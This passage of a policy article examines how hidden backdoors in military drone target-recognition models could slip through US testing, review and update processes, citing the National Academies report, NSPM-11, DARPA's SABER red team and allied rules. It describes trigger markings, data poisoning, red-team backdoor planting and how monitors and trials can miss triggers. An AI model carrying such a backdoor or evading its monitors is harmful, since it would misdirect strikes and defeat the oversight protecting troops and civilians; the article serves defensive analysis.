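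In developmental testing, engineers check whether the detector meets its requirements, partly by running it on images that the contractor didn't use for training. The detector passes if none of these images contains the marking. The directive requires tests that show the AI is "robust according to design requirements", so the tests will be weak if those requirements are. Engineers could also scan the model for backdoors at this stage, though scanners in the US intelligence programme on trojans often failed on unfamiliar kinds of model.

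In operational testing, soldiers use the whole weapon under realistic conditions. The directive calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a mock enemy may use camouflage, decoys and jamming. Suppose the drone makes 300 engagements without a wrong strike. If the true error rate were 1 percent, a perfect score would have only about a 5 percent chance, since

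0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

The Army can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 percent in conditions like those of the trial. If no truck in the trial had the marking, the result provides no information about trucks that do.

### What the Air Force learned about triggers

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined these problems for the Air Force. Its report, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), calls backdoors "particularly insidious" and says it is "intractable to test against all possible triggers". The committee recommended making backdoors hard to plant and using monitors that check an AI system while it runs. To test a monitor, testers would make a model fail through a simulated backdoor and check whether the monitor detected it.

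A red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would, could run this test on the Army's drone. Suppose it plants 20 different backdoors in copies of the detector and the monitor catches 17. The measured detection rate is 85 percent, but with so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 62 to 97 percent. That range applies only to backdoors like those the red team invented.

The committee proposed these monitors mainly for attacks that lower a model's overall performance. A marking that appears on one truck in 10,000 would hardly change that performance. To catch it, the monitors would have to check individual decisions, for example by comparing each reported launcher with a thermal image.

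The committee also judged that attacks requiring unrestricted access to a model are unlikely to be practical against fielded Air Force systems, because ordinary cybersecurity would keep the enemy out. This is a fair criticism of much academic research on patches, but it is less convincing for backdoors, because a supplier has full access before delivery and the committee warned that open-source components may contain material from an adversary. The committee also found that ordinary hacking may be the bigger danger to military AI, which is a reason not to spend the whole security budget on finding triggers.

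In research on defences, the committee found that standard datasets don't simulate real operations well, that defences trained on known attacks don't work against new ones, and that more robust models often perform worse. It also found that researchers did not understand well how such attacks affect people working with AI, which matters when an operator has to decide whether to believe a strange target report.

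### From the final review to the battlefield

Before fielding, the senior reviewers must confirm that the tests assessed the drone under realistic conditions and that operators can understand it and switch it off. They also check for a system that monitors changes in the drone's data, use and surroundings. If the earlier tests all missed the marking, the reviewers won't find it in the results. They could still insist on small release groups, a limited area, or a person's approval for strikes on vehicles near friendly forces.

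Under U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the directive's separate testing rules still apply. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, now requires the department to notify Congress of waivers.

The marking may not appear until the drone is in use on a real battlefield. Three units might each report one unexplained strike on a truck and blame bad light or a confusing angle. Someone who saw all three reports would have a better chance of noticing the marking.

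A US Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would create a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind each target selection. If those records included the original images, investigators could run them through another model and check which targets the two models classified differently.

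### Every update reopens the question

Even if the drone passes every check with a clean model, the contractor may introduce a backdoor later, when it retrains the model on new images or switches to a newer pretrained one. The directive requires the military to test later changes to make sure they haven't degraded "critical safety features". It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Routine retraining may not substantially change any of these, even though it can change any of the model's weights.

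If each monthly update had a 1 percent chance of introducing a backdoor, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one in two years would be

1 − 0.99^24 ≈ 21 percent

Nobody knows the real chance per update, but a single approval gives less assurance as updates accumulate. Fully retesting every update may be impractical. If a trial takes eight weeks and updates arrive every four, the Army must skip half of them, test several at once, or field some without a full trial.

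The enemy may also influence the updates. Drone images from the front are valuable training data, but the enemy controls part of what the images show. The National Academies committee called this an inherent trade-off, because frequent retraining keeps a model current but gives the enemy more chances to manipulate it.

The directive requires tests showing that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the Army has a trusted replacement within a day of discovering the backdoor, it can avoid weeks of wrong strikes or weeks without the drone. The committee suggested considering "battle reserve" models, and one of these could be the replacement if the Army built it from a different pretrained model and kept it away from the main contractor.

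NSPM-11 orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An unannounced model update would violate such a contract. A hidden backdoor would too, because it lets somebody degrade the system. But the government can only use the contract to punish a supplier after somebody finds the backdoor, and the contract won't deter an enemy who deceives an honest supplier.

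The clause probably has more to do with suppliers that restrict how the military uses their products. The memorandum assessed by Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly impose such limits. Many observers see that provision as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

### More research, fewer testers

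Since 2023, the US has started several efforts to address the weaknesses the committee identified. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, launched SABER, a programme to build a red team for battlefield AI. The programme focuses on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft, and its methods include data poisoning and physical patches. The team could provide the realistic attacks that academic datasets lack, but DARPA does not appear to have published how often it succeeds.

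DARPA's *AI Forge*, a June 2026 guide for university researchers, says that national security requires AI that can act "at a pace that exceeds traditional human oversight". Such a system may, by design, act too fast for an operator on the loop to intervene, in which case stopping it in time would depend on automatic limits.

DARPA also wants a verifiable record of an AI system's history from training to deployment. Before using an update, staff should be able to check exactly what is running, what has changed and which parts AI wrote. Knowing which parts AI wrote already matters in practice, as new Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

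The methods DARPA lists include cryptographic signatures, reproducible training and tests that compare the behaviour of successive versions. Reproducible training could be especially useful against a dishonest contractor. The Army could repeat the training itself, using the original model and the data the contractor declared, and look for unexplained differences from the model the contractor delivered. But repeating the training would also reproduce any backdoor in the original model or the data. Comparing the behaviour of two versions, like other tests, can miss a backdoor if the test inputs don't include its trigger.

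Congress's 2026 defence act also includes a framework for assessing AI models and another that sets security requirements for buying AI systems, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The security framework must address data poisoning and tampering. NSPM-11 also gave officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The methods may be classified, so outsiders may never learn whether they include a check for triggers.

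At the same time, the Pentagon has fewer people to do independent testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to cut its staff from 94 to 46, saying some of its work was redundant. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The directive makes this office responsible for standards on testing changes to a weapon and collecting data after fielding. The armed services do much of the testing themselves, but the cuts weaken the office best placed to tell a service that its own test was inadequate.

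The Senate committee's draft would write the directive's existing review process into law, specify testing criteria and make the same office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries. According to a committee summary quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), it would also set standards for human judgement. Putting the review into law would matter because the Pentagon can change its directive without asking Congress. As of early December, the bill was not yet law.

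### The UK, NATO and the EU

The UK's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, including systems that recommend targets but aren't weapons themselves. Parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people, in some cases ministers. Teams also have to manage safety and security throughout a system's life. This broad coverage is an advantage over Directive 3000.09, but neither policy prescribes a standard test for hidden triggers.

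NATO leaves weapons approval to its members. In 2021, they agreed on six principles for responsible military AI, including traceability, reliability and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2024, they called for shared testing across the alliance, which could let a large member find a backdoor that a smaller one lacks the staff to look for.

NATO also buys systems for its own headquarters. In 2025, it acquired a version of Maven only six months after setting out its requirements. Sharing one system helps allies work from the same information, but a backdoor in it could mislead all of them at once.

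The EU AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its rule against poisoned data and models, which will apply to high-risk civilian systems, therefore doesn't protect a military target-recognition model. An army might benefit indirectly if its supplier also sells the same system for a high-risk civilian use and has to secure that version. Each member state has to set its own rules for models made only for weapons.

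### The dispute over speed

The Trump administration argues that slow approval is dangerous. In NSPM-11, the president blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that delayed military AI while competitors kept deploying it. In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to make it possible to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

Drones have made the argument more urgent. Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together, with initial operations due to begin by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone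 pursuits*). In November, Hegseth issued a corrected memo to reform the lengthy process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to Hegseth that a rapid update of the directive could endanger US troops, allies and partners (Gallego, 2026). He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Human Rights Watch wants stricter control because it doubts that the directive protects the human judgement needed to comply with the laws of war.

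Other observers see the policy as more than a choice between speed and caution. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes NSPM-11 as part of the administration's "more cautious, custodial stance", even though it also calls for faster adoption. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, accept that battlefield technology is changing faster than armed forces and look for ways to improve weapons reviews.

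More testing time alone is a poor defence against backdoors. Suppose a new counter-drone weapon would stop three more attacks a week, so delaying it for another 12 weeks of ordinary testing would let 36 attacks through. If there is a 1 percent chance that the weapon has a backdoor and a 20 percent chance that the extra tests would find it, the tests have a 0.2 percent chance of exposing one. Finding backdoors would justify the delay only if a backdoor would let through at least 18,000 attacks. The tests might still be worthwhile because they would also find ordinary faults, which are far more likely.

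Delay does less harm when checks are quick. If verifying a signature and comparing a model with its declared original takes two days, fewer than one extra attack gets through on average during the delay. Gallego's concern about shortened testing is therefore strongest if the Pentagon also drops these quick checks, or if it deploys weapons without limits on where and how often they can fire.

Who tests the systems also matters. A Senate staffer told Breaking Defense that the committee's bill would give the new drone command "some test and evaluation authorities". The command's success will depend on getting drones to troops quickly, so it would have a reason to accept a doubtful test result. An independent test office could provide a second opinion, but only if it has enough staff to examine the drones before the command sends them out.
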